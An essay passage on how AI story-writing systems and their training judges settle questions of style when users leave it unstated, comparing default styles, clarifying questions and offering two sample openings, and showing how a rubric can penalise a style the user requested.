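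Anthropic's *Storytelling sidekick*, offered to developers as a sample of such instructions, tells the model to provide "imaginative plot twists". It doesn't state Anthropic's policy on style, but a developer who copied it would have favoured one kind of story before any user wrote anything.

OpenAI's defaults describe an assistant more than an author. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls the default conversational style "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and objects that great characters aren't polite. OpenAI also lists creativity, along with factual accuracy, among its "basic standards for competence". That seems reasonable, but when the user hasn't said what counts as creative, someone still has to decide.

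These defaults also change without users asking. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI adjusted the tone or style of ChatGPT's Instant models five times, making them more conversational in January and more measured in February. It said that one of the March updates reflected user feedback, so users' combined preferences had shaped the default. None of the updates was specifically about fiction. Users can choose a different base style and tone from a menu, but someone who likes a cheerful assistant may still want bleak stories.

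### One request, three responses

Suppose a user types "write a short story about leaving home". The model can respond to the missing style in three ways.

The model can write in its default style without comment. With the earlier 60/40 split between readers, a plain default satisfies 60% of them. The default also determines things the user may not have thought about, such as whether the heroine eventually comes back, as she often did in gpt-4o-mini's stories.

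A model can ask the user, "Would you like plain or lyrical prose?" Asking helps only if users' answers match their actual choices more often than the default does. If 75% of answers are right, 75% of users are satisfied, but if only 55% are right, fewer users are satisfied than with the default. In *LiteraryTaste*, people's stated tastes predicted their choices poorly, although a question about one particular story should work better than a general survey. The wording also restricts the answer, because a user who wanted a funny story may not think to say so when asked to choose between plain and lyrical.

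Or it can write two openings and let the user pick:

- "Dana put the key through the letterbox and heard it land. The bus was at ten past."
- "All morning the house had been giving her up, room by room, its clocks and cupboards and the gold light on the stairs already leaning towards whoever would come next."

The user doesn't need to know how to describe style to choose between these, and reading them takes a few seconds. Both describe the same moment, which matters if the system will learn from the choice. If the plain version also had a sad ending and the lyrical one a happy ending, the system couldn't tell which difference the user cared about.

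When a user asks for a short story without stating a style, offering two openings is probably the best of the three options. Asking a question is more useful when the model lacks a fact that no draft can supply, such as who the story is for. Even with two openings, the developer chooses how they differ. If they differ in prose style, the developer has assumed that prose style matters most, and a user who dislikes both learns only that they want something else.

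### Writing for someone else

The person making the request may not be the reader. A father who loves bleak, minimal fiction might ask for a story about leaving home that he can read to his daughter the night before her first school trip. A rubric fitted to his taste would reward a bleak story, even if it kept her awake. With advertising copy, one of the tasks in Bai and colleagues' study, the customers' reaction matters more than whether the copywriter enjoys the prose.

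The user can fix this by naming the reader, so the rubric can include a criterion for that reader. Zhao and colleagues' instructions already ask for criteria that suit the audience. But if the request says only "for my daughter", the model has to guess what she likes, probably from assumptions about girls in general. The father knows her better and should be able to correct the guess.

Sometimes the user's taste should prevail even though other people will read the result. A novelist who asks for help with a chapter is trying to write her own book, and a good assistant wouldn't quietly adjust it to suit the average reader. Deferring to the user's taste is harder to defend when one person publishes hundreds of novels in the same style, because that person is choosing for many readers who had no say in the request. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that AI-generated books have already become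 popular on Kindle.

### When the judge doesn't know the style

Even a clear request from the right person can fail if the judge treats the requested style as a fault. Suppose the user wants the story about leaving home told by a twelve-year-old in long, run-on sentences. The rubric gives 0.3 of the weight to the requested style, 0.4 to controlled prose and 0.3 to plot. One story does what the user asked, and the judge gives it 9 for requested style, 3 for controlled prose and 7 for plot. Another story uses tidy, adult sentences and gets 4, 8 and 7. The first scores 6.0 and the second 6.5, so training pushes the model away from the requested style, even though the rubric includes it. Writer-R1 instructs its judge to act as a rigorous academic reviewer, so that judge could easily penalize a requested style in this way.

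The developer could reword the second criterion as "prose that suits this narrator", or require a story to match the requested style before any other criterion counts. Neither change will help if the judge can't recognise the style.

A system that plans stories can also override a user's request. One component of Fabula gives each significant character in a scene an objective, something at stake and an obstacle. If a user asks for a four-part story without conflict, the planner may add conflict anyway, even if the setting and names follow the request, much like the stories that changed the country but kept the plot.

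Before training, a developer can test the judge on published stories in the requested style. If well-loved stories with child narrators lose marks for their sentences, the criterion or the judge needs to change. Hume similarly thought critics should give up a rule if readers enjoy the supposed fault. The test won't work for a style that nobody has published yet, and the person who asked for it may be the only one who can say whether the model got it right.
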